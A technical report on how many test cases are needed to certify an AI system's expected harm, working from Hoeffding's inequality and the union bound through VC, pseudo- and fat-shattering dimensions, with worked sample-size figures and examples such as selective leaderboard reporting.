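# Sample sizes for certifying model harm uniformly over classes of decision rules

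## What a harm certificate says, and how many cases one rule needs

A harm certificate is a statistical statement that, except with a small stated probability, the average harm an AI system would cause in use lies within a stated margin of the harm testers measured on a sample of cases. The mathematics comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how far results on a finite sample carry over to other cases. The basic tool is Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 for a single decision rule, and the union bound for a finite list of rules. Developers usually have more than one rule to consider. They may have dozens of candidate versions of a model, or a filter whose threshold an operator can adjust, and certifying all of these together takes more test cases than certifying one.

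### Cases, rules and harm

For an assistant that either answers or refuses requests, a case is one request together with anything else the system observes before it acts, such as the earlier conversation. A decision rule maps what the system observes to what it does. One rule might run a risk classifier on each request and refuse when the score exceeds 0.7. Changing the cut-off to 0.8 gives a different rule, as does changing the system prompt or fine-tuning the assistant again. The rule class is the set of rules that a certificate has to cover.

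Many assistants choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, the results of two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. To account for this randomness in the mathematics, it is enough to count the random draw as part of the case.

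In this report, harm is a number from 0 to 1 for one case under one rule. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) used such a score from StrongREJECT, an evaluator in which a second language model acts as judge. A refusal scores 0. For any other response, the judge rates how specific and how convincing the harmful information is, each from 1 to 5, then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.75.

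The expected harm of a rule is its average harm over the distribution from which cases come. Nobody can observe this, so testers use measured harm, the average over the n cases they drew. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for accuracy. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed questions of a test and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has extra uncertainty from which questions ended up in the test.

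The n cases have to be held out, meaning that the developer used them neither to train the model nor to choose the rule. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme built on held-out data. Model developers cannot access these data, according to the PYMNTS article *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A certificate also includes a margin ε, the largest gap it allows between measured and expected harm, and a failure probability δ, the chance that the gap exceeds ε. Both are 0.05 in the running example. If measured harm is 0.03, the certified upper bound on expected harm is 0.08, so an auditor with a limit of 0.10 can pass the system.

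The 5 per cent means that, of all the samples of that size that testers might have drawn, at most one in twenty would give an estimate that is off by more than the margin. It does not mean that 95 per cent of answers are harmless.

### One rule, fixed in advance

Suppose the developer chooses one rule before anyone looks at the test cases. Its harm scores on the n cases are then independent numbers between 0 and 1 with the same expected value, and the question is how far the sample mean can differ from that value.

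The proof of Hoeffding's inequality is short. Write Δ for expected harm minus measured harm, and look at exp(λΔ) for some positive number λ, a quantity that grows very fast when the gap is large. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the average of exp(λΔ) is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). Markov's inequality (a positive quantity can exceed t times its average with probability at most 1/t) turns this into a bound on the probability that Δ reaches ε, namely exp(λ²/(8n) − λε). The best choice of λ is 4nε, which gives exp(−2nε²). The same argument works for gaps in the other direction, and adding the two gives

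P(|measured harm − expected harm| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With the margin ε and the failure probability δ both at 0.05, the required number of cases n is 738. Cutting ε to 0.01 raises n to 18,445, whereas cutting δ to 0.01 raises it only to 1,060. The formula does not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible requests. Hoeffding, in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994), derived bounds that depend only on the endpoints of each score's range, so they hold for any distribution of cases.

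An auditor concerned only that harm is higher than measured can use a one-sided bound. The formula becomes ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), or 600 cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) gives this bound as a way to check a safety constraint on a fine-tuned language model, and Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, uses it as an upper limit on a classifier's future error. This report uses the two-sided version.

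Most published evaluations that report uncertainty use the standard error instead. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it beneath every score. The justification is the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed. This method requires fewer cases. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a 95 per cent interval of ±0.05 takes at most about 385 cases, or about 62 if the standard deviation is 0.2. But the theorem describes what happens as n grows, and as Sutherland (2025) points out in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, it implies nothing in particular about any finite n. Hoeffding's inequality holds at every n, which is part of the reason it requires 738 cases rather than 385.

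Part of it is slack in Hoeffding's bounds, which, according to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), were not improved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand supplied missing factors in two of them. The slack is worst when harm is rare and the scores hardly vary. In those cases, other methods need far fewer cases, including tests that a system passes only with zero failures.

### A rule picked for its low score

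Now suppose the developer has 1,000 versions of the assistant, runs all of them on the same 738 cases and keeps the one with the lowest measured harm. Suppose also that each version gives a fully harmful answer to half of all requests, with chance alone deciding which ones for each version, so that every version has an expected harm of 0.5. For any one version, the probability of a measured harm below 0.45 is about 0.0036, well within what the certificate allows. But among 1,000 versions, an average of three or four will score that low, and the chance that at least one does is about 97 per cent. The version the developer keeps will typically show a harm of about 0.44. With only ten test cases, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one version shows no harm at all.

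Something like this has happened on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the leaderboard let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. To see how much scores could differ by chance, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap was well within the stated error of each score, so neither measurement was faulty, but publishing only the higher score tends to overstate how good a model is.

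The logical slip is one of word order. Hoeffding's inequality supports this statement:

for each rule in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, measured harm is within ε of expected harm.

A developer who picks a rule after seeing the scores needs a stronger one:

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every rule in the class at once, measured harm is within ε of expected harm.

Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, explains the difference through bad samples, meaning samples that would misrepresent a given rule. Each rule has its own set of bad samples, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the size of each set without identifying the samples in it. If 20 rules each have bad samples that make up 5 per cent of all possible samples, and none of the sets overlap, then together the sets cover every possible sample. Any sample the testers draw will misrepresent one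 of the 20 rules, and if it makes that rule look safe, a search for the lowest score is likely to find that rule.

The second statement is a uniform guarantee, which learning theorists call uniform convergence. It is useful because it holds for whichever rule the developer chooses, whether they choose it for the lowest harm, for a compromise between harm and usefulness, or arbitrarily.

### The union bound for a finite class

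For a class of K rules the uniform guarantee takes one more step. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are related. This is the union bound. Let the events be "the sample misrepresents rule 1 by more than ε", "the sample misrepresents rule 2 by more than ε" and so on. Each has probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²), so the probability that the sample misrepresents any of the K rules is at most 2K exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, as Ng does in *CS229 Lecture notes*, his machine learning course at Stanford, gives

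n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

| Rules in the class (K) | Cases needed (ε = δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 27 | 1,397 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 |

Increasing the number of rules from a thousand to a million adds fewer than 1,400 cases to the required sample. At this margin, every additional 139 cases halve the probability of a misleading sample for each rule. Doubling the number of rules doubles the sum of these probabilities, and 139 more cases bring the sum back to where it was. The required number of cases therefore grows with the logarithm of K.

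The guarantee also limits the extra harm a developer risks by choosing a rule based on measured harm. Suppose she deploys the rule with the lowest measured harm. Its expected harm is at most ε above its measured harm. Its measured harm is no higher than that of the safest rule in the class, meaning the one with the lowest expected harm. The safest rule's measured harm is at most ε above its expected harm. So the deployed rule's expected harm is at most 2ε above the safest rule's, or 0.10 in the running example.

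Zhu (2019), in *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, gives an example with very little data. The United States has about 3,100 counties and had held 56 presidential elections. Suppose someone searches the records and finds a county that voted for the winner every time. Under strong simplifying assumptions, a one-sided bound that accounts for the search guarantees only that the county will be wrong in at most 31 per cent of future elections. If someone had named the county before the first election, the bound would have been 16 per cent.

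Correcting for the number of comparisons can change published conclusions. In a public comparison of several models that *evalci* re-analyses, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks lose statistical significance after this correction.

The union bound can also require more cases than necessary, because it does not account for similarity between rules. Two filters with cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.71 refuse almost the same requests, so a sample that gives a wrong estimate of harm for one will nearly always give a wrong estimate for the other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers similarity between models as one explanation for why benchmarks reused for years show so little of the expected overfitting.

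For an infinite class the formula gives no number, since ln K is infinite. Filters whose cut-off can be any real number between 0 and 1 already form such a class. Every class becomes finite if we count only the rules a computer can store in a fixed number of bits, but Ng tries this and finds it not entirely satisfying. In the running example, a cut-off stored in 64 bits gives 2⁶⁴ possible rules and requires about 9,600 cases, while one stored in 32 bits requires about 5,200. The filter behaves in practically the same way in both formats, so the difference is an artefact of the counting. For a neural network, this method requires impractically many cases. Sutherland calculates that a 100-megabyte network, small by present standards, would need about 28 billion examples to guarantee learning to within 0.2 of the best possible error, with only 50 per cent confidence. A harm certificate for all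 networks of that size, at the margin of 0.05, would take about 111 billion. An infinite class needs a measure of how differently its rules can behave on a given set of cases, such as the pseudo-dimension.

### What the certificate assumes

All of these numbers rest on five assumptions, and a larger sample does not repair any of them.

Testers must draw the cases independently, although Hoeffding showed that drawing requests at random without repeats from a finite log is also valid. Ten paraphrases of one request are not independent, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error. If it triples, 738 clustered cases give about as much precision as 82 independent ones.

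The test cases must also come from the deployment distribution, meaning the distribution of cases the system handles in use. Ng counts this and independence as the most important assumptions of the theory. If a red team wrote the test requests, the certificate covers average harm over the requests that this red team would write, which may be far above or below the average over real users' requests.

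The third condition is that the class is fixed before anyone sees the data, and developers can break it without noticing. A developer who reads the failures, rewrites the system prompt to prevent them and tests again on the same cases is testing a rule that was not on the original list. To cover that rule, K would have to count every prompt she might have written had the sample come out differently. Keeping the cases secret only partly solves the problem, because developers can still use the scores they get back to shape the next version.

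The inequality requires harm to have a known maximum, so it gives no sample size for losses without a ceiling. If harm runs from 0 to M, the sample size grows by a factor of M². For financial losses of up to $10,000 per case and a margin of $50, certifying one rule takes 73,778 cases.

Finally, the scores must be correct. The certificate bounds the average score that the judge would give, so if the judge underrates harm by 0.04 on average, true expected harm is 0.04 higher than the quantity being bounded, at any n. The StrongREJECT template, which *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reproduces in its benchmark of harmfulness judges, includes an instruction to err towards higher scores, which is the right direction for a safety certificate. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, the judge was given only the request and the final response, so a model that worked out a dangerous procedure in its visible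 reasoning and then declined to answer would have scored 0.

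## The pseudo-dimension and the sample-size theorem

There are infinitely many filters with a cut-off between 0 and 1, but on 100 test cases they can behave in at most 101 different ways. All cut-offs between two neighbouring risk scores in the test set refuse the same test requests, so they have the same measured harm. This suggests applying the union bound to the 101 behaviours instead of the infinitely many filters.

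This idea fails as it stands because the union bound applies only to a list fixed before the testers draw the cases, and the 101 behaviours depend on which cases they draw. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem in 1971 for harm that is either 0 or 1, and David Pollard extended their solution to graded scores in 1984. In the resulting theorem, a whole number d, the dimension of the class, replaces the logarithm of the number of rules.

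### Shattering and dimension

Suppose first that harm is either 0 or 1, so that n cases have 2ⁿ possible patterns of harm. A class of rules shatters the n cases if, for each pattern, some rule in the class produces it. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the class shatters. To prove that the dimension is d, it is enough to find one set of d cases that the class shatters and show that it shatters no set of d + 1 cases.

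For the filter with one cut-off, let an answered request count as harm 1 and a refused request as harm 0. The class shatters any single request, since a low cut-off refuses it and a high one answers it. If two requests have risk scores of 0.3 and 0.6, a cut-off of 0.2 refuses both, 0.5 answers only the first, and 0.7 answers both, but no cut-off answers only the second. For the same reason, the class shatters no other pair, so its VC dimension is 1.

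A second cut-off raises the pseudo-dimension to 2. Suppose the system sends a request to a human reviewer when the request's score lies between the two cut-offs, and count harm as 1 when the system makes the wrong choice about review. For the requests at 0.3 and 0.6, suitable bands contain the first score only, the second only, both or neither. With three requests, no band can contain the outer two scores and leave out the middle one. The result is the same whichever requests should go to review, because this only swaps 0 and 1 at fixed places in each pattern, and a complete set of patterns stays complete.

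With graded harm, a rule can produce a different score on every case, so patterns of 0 and 1 no longer describe it. To define the pseudo-dimension, we recover yes/no patterns by setting one threshold for each case, the same for all rules, and recording only whether a rule's harm is above or below it. The class shatters a set of cases if, for some choice of thresholds, its rules produce every pattern of above and below. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Suppose the request at 0.3 has harm 0.8 if answered, the request at 0.6 has harm 0.2 if answered, and refusals have harm 0. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.1 separate answers from refusals, but the pattern that was missing before is still missing, so the pseudo-dimension of the one-cut-off filter is also 1.

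Equivalently, the pseudo-dimension of a class of rules is the VC dimension of a class of yes/no functions, one for each rule. A rule's function takes a case and a number c, and returns yes if the rule's harm on that case is at least c. Bartlett and Tewari use this definition in *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics* to extend results about yes/no functions to graded ones.

Gupta and Roughgarden (2015) note in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* that a finite class of K rules has a pseudo-dimension of at most log₂ K, because shattering d cases takes at least 2ᵈ different rules. A class of a thousand versions of an assistant therefore has a pseudo-dimension of at most 9.

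The pseudo-dimension of a class isn't always the number of adjustable settings. The two are equal for linear functions, so all weighted sums of ten features plus a constant have a pseudo-dimension of 11. But a class with only one setting can have an infinite pseudo-dimension. Let the setting be a number t between 0 and 1, and let the harm on case k be the k-th binary digit of t. For any n, every pattern of harm on the first n cases matches the first n digits of some t, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite. This example is artificial, but it shows that a bound on the pseudo-dimension has to depend on how harm varies with the settings.

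### From decision rules to harm functions

The definitions above concern harm functions, but developers choose among decision rules. David Haussler, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, connected the two in 1992. In his framework, a system observes an instance x and takes an action a, and then an outcome y becomes known. A loss l(y, a) measures how bad action a is when the outcome is y. A decision rule h turns each instance x into an action h(x), so its loss on the case (x, y) is l(y, h(x)). This function from cases to losses is the rule's harm function.

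In one of Haussler's examples, an instance is a horse race, an action is a bet and the outcome is the order of the first three horses. Earlier work in computational learning theory had mostly dealt with yes/no functions and often assumed that a perfect one was available. Haussler's framework allows any kind of action and any bounded loss. It also does not require the class to contain a good rule, which matters for a harm certificate because the auditor does not know in advance whether any version of the system is safe.

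The framework requires that the outcome not depend on the action, though it may depend on the instance. A bettor can work out what any other bet on a past race would have cost because, leaving aside very large bets, the bet did not affect which horse won. One record of races is therefore enough to score every betting rule. A log of conversations is not enough to score every rule for an assistant, because it contains only what followed the answer the assistant actually gave. If the assistant had refused the first request, the user might have rephrased it, given up or gone elsewhere. For a single request and a single response, testers can avoid this problem by running each rule on the request and scoring what it produces. For an agent whose early actions change what it later observes, they need a simulator or some other way to find out what would have happened.

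The pseudo-dimension of a class of rules can differ greatly from that of their harm functions. In the binary-digit example, each rule outputs the same number t for every case, so the class of rules has a pseudo-dimension of 1, and all the complexity comes from the harm. The two dimensions agree when actions are real numbers and, on each case, harm either strictly rises or strictly falls with the action, because each threshold on harm then corresponds to a threshold on the action.

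The pseudo-dimension and the VC dimension are also closely related for systems that only answer or refuse. Each case then has two possible harm scores, one for answering and one for refusing, so the rule's decision determines its score. The pseudo-dimension of the harm functions is therefore at most the VC dimension of the decisions, however finely the judge grades harm. This assumes that the rules differ only in when they refuse. If they also differ in what they answer, the wording of the answers adds to the complexity.

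### How the proof works

The aim is to bound the probability that measured harm differs from expected harm by more than ε for at least one rule in the class. Let harm lie between 0 and 1.

The first step is to imagine a second sample of n cases, independent of the real one and from the same distribution. Nobody has to collect it. Suppose some rule's average harm on the real sample differs from its expected harm by more than ε. The imaginary sample played no part in singling out this rule, so we can apply Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to bound the probability of large deviations. If n is at least 2/ε² (800 cases in the running example), the rule's average harm on the imaginary sample is within ε/2 of its expected harm with probability at least one half. When it is, the rule's averages on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. The probability that the real average is off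 by more than ε for some rule is therefore at most twice the probability that the two averages differ by more than ε/2 for some rule.

This removes expected harm from the problem. Only the harm scores on 2n cases remain.

Next, we pair each case in the real sample with the case in the same position in the imaginary one, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether its two cases swap places. Since all the cases come independently from one distribution, swapping doesn't change any probabilities. We can therefore hold the 2n cases fixed and treat the coin tosses as the only source of chance. For a single rule, the difference between the two sample averages is now an average of n independent terms, each between −1 and 1 and equally likely to be positive or negative. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this difference exceeds ε/2 by 2 exp(−nε²/8).

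With the 2n cases fixed, the union bound finally has a list to work on. If harm is 0 or 1, the list contains the different patterns of harm that the class can produce on these cases. Write S(2n) for the largest number of patterns on any 2n cases. Then

P(some rule is off by more than ε) ≤ 4 S(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

The bound is useful only if S(2n) grows more slowly than the exponential term shrinks. Sauer's lemma, which several mathematicians found independently, limits the number of patterns on m cases to at most (em/d)ᵈ when the VC dimension is d and m is at least d. The number of patterns may double with each new case until m reaches d, but after that it grows only polynomially. For d = 11 and 1,000 cases, the lemma allows fewer than 10²⁷ of the more than 10³⁰⁰ possible patterns.

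With graded harm there may still be infinitely many lists of scores on the 2n cases, so the proof needs a finite cover. This is a set of harm functions such that every function in the class is close to one of them, with an average difference of at most ε/8 over the 2n cases. Replacing a function by its neighbour in the cover changes the difference between the two sample averages by at most ε/4. If the samples disagree by more than ε/2 about the original function, they disagree by more than ε/4 about its neighbour. The union bound over the cover gives

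P(some rule is off by more than ε) ≤ 4 N exp(−nε²/32),

where N is the covering number, the size of the smallest such cover (taken at its largest over all sets of 2n cases).

It remains to bound N by the pseudo-dimension, which Pollard does with a probabilistic argument. He takes the largest possible collection of functions from the class in which every two differ by more than γ on average over the cases. These functions form a cover at distance γ, because any function further than γ from all of them could have been added to the collection. He then draws a case and a threshold between 0 and 1 at random. For any two functions in the collection, the threshold falls between their values on that case with probability equal to their average difference, which is more than γ. After m such draws, the chance that none has separated the two functions is at most exp(−γm).

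If there are N functions in the collection, taking m to be about ln(2N)/γ is enough to give at least N/2 of them, on average, patterns of above and below that no other function in the collection shares. But the class has pseudo-dimension d, so by Sauer's lemma there are at most (em/d)ᵈ patterns. Both statements can hold only if N is less than

2 ((2e/γ) ln(2e/γ))ᵈ.

This limit does not depend on n or on the distribution of cases. With γ = ε/8, the failure probability is at most

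8 ((16e/ε) ln(16e/ε))ᵈ exp(−nε²/32),

which goes to zero as n grows, for any finite d.

### The rate and its lower bound

Solving the last expression for n gives a sample size of order (1/ε²)(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)). The best known theorem has no factor ln(1/ε). In the form that Gupta and Roughgarden give, there is a constant C such that, for any class of harm functions with values from 0 to M and pseudo-dimension d, and for any distribution of cases,

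n ≥ C (M²/ε²)(d + ln(1/δ))

is enough for a uniform guarantee with margin ε and failure probability δ. The constant is the same for all classes, but they do not state its value.

The theorem does not require the rules to be predictors. Gupta and Roughgarden apply it to algorithms, with running time or solution quality in place of harm. *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) uses the same rate for the settings of a learning procedure, each of which maps a training problem to a validation loss.

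The extra logarithm comes from using a cover at one fixed distance. The union bound treats every function in a fine cover as though its harm scores could fluctuate over the whole range from 0 to 1, even though most of these functions are nearly identical to one another. Chaining avoids this by using a sequence of covers, at distances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each harm function becomes a coarse approximation plus a series of ever smaller corrections. The finer levels have many more corrections, but each one fluctuates less. At level k, the largest fluctuation is of order 2⁻ᵏ√(kd/n), and these sum over all levels to a constant times √(d/n). Setting that equal to ε gives n of order d/ε². Proofs that use Sauer's lemma directly, as in the yes/no case above, have a logarithm of n/d instead, for much the same reason.

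For yes/no harm, the rate is optimal up to a constant factor. *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces* (Holzman, Moran and Shlimovich, 2026) gives it as the sharp sample size for classes of VC dimension d, crediting work from 1989 and 1994. The paper also notes that if the distribution of cases can be anything, finite VC dimension is necessary however the tester estimates harm from the sample.

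A shattered set shows why the sample must grow with d. Suppose the deployment distribution consists of 11 equally common kinds of request, and the class shatters them. In any sample, some kinds will make up more than one-eleventh of the cases and others less. Because the class contains every pattern, it contains a rule that does harm on exactly the under-represented kinds. This rule's measured harm falls below its true harm by about √((d − 1)/(2πn)) on average. Reducing the average shortfall to 0.05 takes about 640 cases. Keeping the shortfall below 0.05 in 95 of 100 samples takes about 1,250, on a normal approximation, compared with the 738 that Hoeffding's inequality requires for one rule.

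### Explicit numbers for dimension 11

Let the class have dimension 11, which is the VC dimension of filters that compare a weighted sum of ten features with an adjustable cut-off. Let ε and δ both be 0.05, as before.

For yes/no harm, combining the bound with Sauer's lemma leads to the condition

nε²/8 ≥ ln(4/δ) + d ln(2en/d).

Since n appears on both sides, we solve for it by repeated substitution, which settles at about 447,000 after a few rounds. At n = 447,200, the logarithm on the right is 12.31, so the right side is 11 × 12.31 + ln 80 ≈ 135.4 + 4.4 = 139.8, which matches the left side.

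For graded harm, the covering argument requires (32/ε²) [ln(8/δ) + d ln((16e/ε) ln(16e/ε))] cases, which is 12,800 × (5.08 + 11 × 8.68), or about 1.29 million. Bartlett and Tewari quote a bound that they describe as a weak form of known results. For harm between 0 and 1, it limits the failure probability to 8 (32e/ε)²ᵈ exp(−nε²/64), so it requires 25,600 × (5.08 + 22 × 7.46), or about 4.33 million cases.

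| Basis for the sample size, d = 11 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from 11 shattered kinds of request | about 1,250 |
| Rate with the constant C set to 1 | about 5,600 |
| Classical VC bound, yes/no harm | about 447,000 |
| Covering argument, graded harm | about 1,290,000 |
| Form quoted by Bartlett and Tewari | about 4,330,000 |

The figure of 447,000 also holds for graded harm if the filters only answer or refuse and their answers are fixed. There are then at most as many lists of harm scores as patterns of decisions, so Sauer's lemma bounds the number of lists directly and no cover is needed.

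Most of the difference between the rows comes from the method of proof. The VC figure is about 80 times the figure for constant one. A factor of 8 comes from the exponent, because comparing with an imaginary sample halves the margin and swapping doubles the range of each term. The remaining factor of 10 comes almost entirely from the logarithm in Sauer's lemma. The form that Bartlett and Tewari quote differs from the covering argument only in having 64 in place of 32 and a simpler, larger bound on the cover. These rows describe the same class and the same kind of harm, so the threefold difference between them is due to the choice of theorem and not to how hard the system is to test.

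The figure of 5,600 assumes that C is 1, which no theorem cited here proves is possible. A developer who tests on 5,600 cases and cites the rate therefore has only an order-of-magnitude estimate of the required sample size, not a certificate. The large figures are sufficient, but a smaller sample might be too. For yes/no classes of dimension 11, the smallest sample that works for every class and every distribution is between about 1,250 and 447,000.

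The dimension alone does not determine how many cases a particular class needs. A class of 2,048 rules may have dimension 11, but the union bound shows that 2,263 cases are enough to certify it. An auditor should therefore count the rules first and use the dimension only when the count is infinite or very large.

The rate is more reliable for comparisons than for absolute numbers. Doubling the dimension to 22 nearly doubles the VC figure, to about 880,000. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 adds fewer than 6,000 cases. A developer with a fixed budget can also solve the formula for the margin it guarantees. With 10,000 cases and dimension 11, the margin is 0.28, which is too wide for most limits on harm that anyone would want to certify.

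Haussler himself thought the constants in bounds of this kind were too large for choosing sample sizes in practice. Simulations from November 2026 suggest how loose the bounds can be. Gorriz trained linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, repeated this 60 times at each of seven sample sizes, and estimated the true error of each classifier on 10,000 fresh cases. The true error was about 0.22 throughout. He computed upper limits on the true error from the training error, including a uniform VC bound that covers every linear classifier. This bound was 1 with 200 cases or fewer, which rules nothing out, and fell to 0.827 at 500 cases, 0.669 at 1,000 and 0.441 at 5,000. It showed that the classifier was better than guessing only at 5,000 cases. The classical formula above gives nearly the same result, with a margin of 0.225 at 5,000 cases for dimension 3, the dimension of linear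 classifiers with two features.

The actual gap was much smaller. The averages Gorriz reports imply that training error was about 0.02 below true error at 50 cases and almost equal to it at 5,000. His Hoeffding limit, which makes no allowance for training on the same data, was 0.239 at 5,000 cases. Limits of this type mostly stayed above the true error about as often as they should.

This is good evidence that the VC bound was loose for these classifiers on these data, but weaker evidence about the uniform guarantee. Gorriz measured the gap only for the classifier that training selected, whereas the guarantee covers the linear classifier with the largest gap. The VC bound also has to hold for every distribution, including ones like the 11 shattered kinds of request, while his simulations used smooth clusters of points with only two features.

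### Differences too small to matter

Unlike the VC dimension, the pseudo-dimension can depend on differences too small to matter. It counts a set of cases as shattered even if the harm scores lie above and below the thresholds by only 0.000001, which is negligible for an auditor with a margin of 0.05.

The fat-shattering dimension corrects this by including a scale γ. A class shatters a set of cases at scale γ if each case can be assigned a threshold so that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some member of the class has harm at least γ above the threshold on each case marked "above" and at least γ below it on each case marked "below". The dimension is again the size of the largest shattered set. It does not increase as γ increases, and it is never larger than the pseudo-dimension.

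The pseudo-dimension can be infinite even when the fat-shattering dimension is small. Number the possible cases 1, 2, 3, ..., and let the class contain every harm function whose value on case k is at most e⁻ᵏ. This class shatters every finite set of cases, though only by small margins, so its pseudo-dimension is infinite. But shattering at scale γ requires harm on each case to vary by at least 2γ. At γ = 0.05, harm must vary by at least 0.1, which is possible only on the first two cases because harm cannot exceed 0.0498 on case 3 or any later case. The fat-shattering dimension at this scale is therefore 2.

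This example comes from Alon, Ben-David and colleagues. Their *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* proves that a uniform guarantee is possible at every margin exactly when the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. In that case, each margin has a sample size that works for all distributions. If the dimension is infinite at some scale γ, no sample size works for margins smaller than γ. The example class has a finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale, so testers can certify it despite its infinite pseudo-dimension. The lower bound for yes/no harm therefore has no general counterpart for graded harm, because a large pseudo-dimension does not prove that a class needs many cases.

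This precision requires a more complicated sample size. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample size of order (1/ε²)(d ln²(4d/ε²) + ln(1/δ)), where ε is the margin and d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale ε/24. For a margin of 0.05, this scale is about 0.002, and the example class has dimension 5 there. Because of the squared logarithm and the finer scale, the simpler theorem will usually be the better choice for a class with a small pseudo-dimension.

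Aiyer and colleagues also show that, for any fixed list of formulas in ε and δ, there is a class that testers can certify whose required sample grows faster than every formula on the list as ε and δ shrink. The fat-shattering dimension can be finite at every scale and still rise arbitrarily fast as the scale becomes finer.

### When the dimension is infinite

If the class has infinite VC dimension, a test can entirely miss a rule's harm. Suppose the class shatters a set of a million cases, all equally likely in deployment, and the testers draw 10,000 of them. Some rule in the class does no harm on the sampled cases and full harm on all the others. Its measured harm is 0, but its expected harm is at least 0.99. A larger sample does not solve the problem, because the class also shatters larger sets.

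One solution is to make assumptions about the distribution. Holzman and colleagues consider cases that consist of several features, such as the length of a request and its risk score. They assume that the features are not too strongly dependent. Specifically, any event with substantial probability must still have at least some minimum probability when each feature is drawn independently from its own distribution. They prove that, under this assumption, testers need to consider only sets of cases that differ in a single feature. If the class can shatter such sets only up to some limited size, testers can estimate the probabilities of harm for the whole class at once.

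Some rules do harm exactly when two features fall in a particular convex region of the plane. The class of all such rules has infinite VC dimension, because for any finite set of points on a circle, each subset lies in a convex region that contains none of the other points. Along a horizontal or vertical line, however, a convex region is an interval, and intervals can shatter at most two points.

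The usual measured harm may be the wrong estimate in this setting. Holzman and colleagues describe a grid of N rows and N columns with all squares equally likely, and a class in which each rule does harm on exactly one square in every row and every column. If the sample is much smaller than √N, it will probably contain no two squares from the same row or column. Some rule then does harm on every sampled square, so its measured harm is 1, while its expected harm is 1/N. Their theorem relies on a more elaborate estimator that uses the separate features, and on an assumption about deployment that an auditor would have to defend.

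The other option is to ask for less than a certificate. Aiyer and colleagues study how to evaluate generative models against samples from a true distribution. They use a class of tests that score each output 0 or 1, for instance according to whether a piece of code is correct. A model's distance from the truth is the largest difference, over all tests in the class, between its average score and the average score of real data. If the class has finite VC dimension, evaluators can estimate this distance as accurately as they like. The tests correspond to harm functions, and the estimate relies on the same uniform guarantee.

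If the VC dimension is infinite, evaluators can still compare two models and pick one whose distance is at most three times the other's, plus a small error ε. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller factor.

The following procedure for choosing between two models, A and B, achieves the factor of 3. It finds the test in the class on which their average scores differ most, which requires no real data. It then estimates the average score of real data on this test and chooses the model whose score is closer. Suppose it chooses A, and ignore sampling error. B's score on the test differs from that of real data by at most B's distance from the truth. A's score is at least as close, so the scores of A and B differ by at most twice B's distance. Because they differ most on this test, the same bound holds for every test in the class. A's distance from the truth is at most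 this bound plus B's distance, which is three times B's distance.

The only sampling error is in the average of a single test, which the evaluators chose before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality for one rule is therefore enough, and limiting the error in the final comparison to 0.05 takes 2,952 cases, however rich the class of tests is. If the better model's distance is 0.10, the chosen model's distance is then at most 0.35.

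For tests with graded scores between 0 and 1, the factor of 3 is also achievable when the fat-shattering dimension is infinite at some scale. It is an open question whether a smaller factor is possible in that case. Aiyer and colleagues show, however, that if scores have no upper limit, there can be no achievable factor even for a single test.

A comparison of this kind cannot replace a harm certificate, because it ranks two models by their distance from a reference distribution, and both may be far from it. An auditor deciding whether expected harm is below 0.10 for every rule in a class still needs either a class of limited complexity or a defensible assumption about the cases.

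## Rare and severe harms

A certificate with a margin of 0.05 cannot guarantee expected harm below 0.05, even if the test found no harm. For an auditor who tolerates one fully harmful answer in 10,000, that limit is 500 times too high. On a service that handles a million requests a day, it would permit 50,000 fully harmful answers a day instead of 100.

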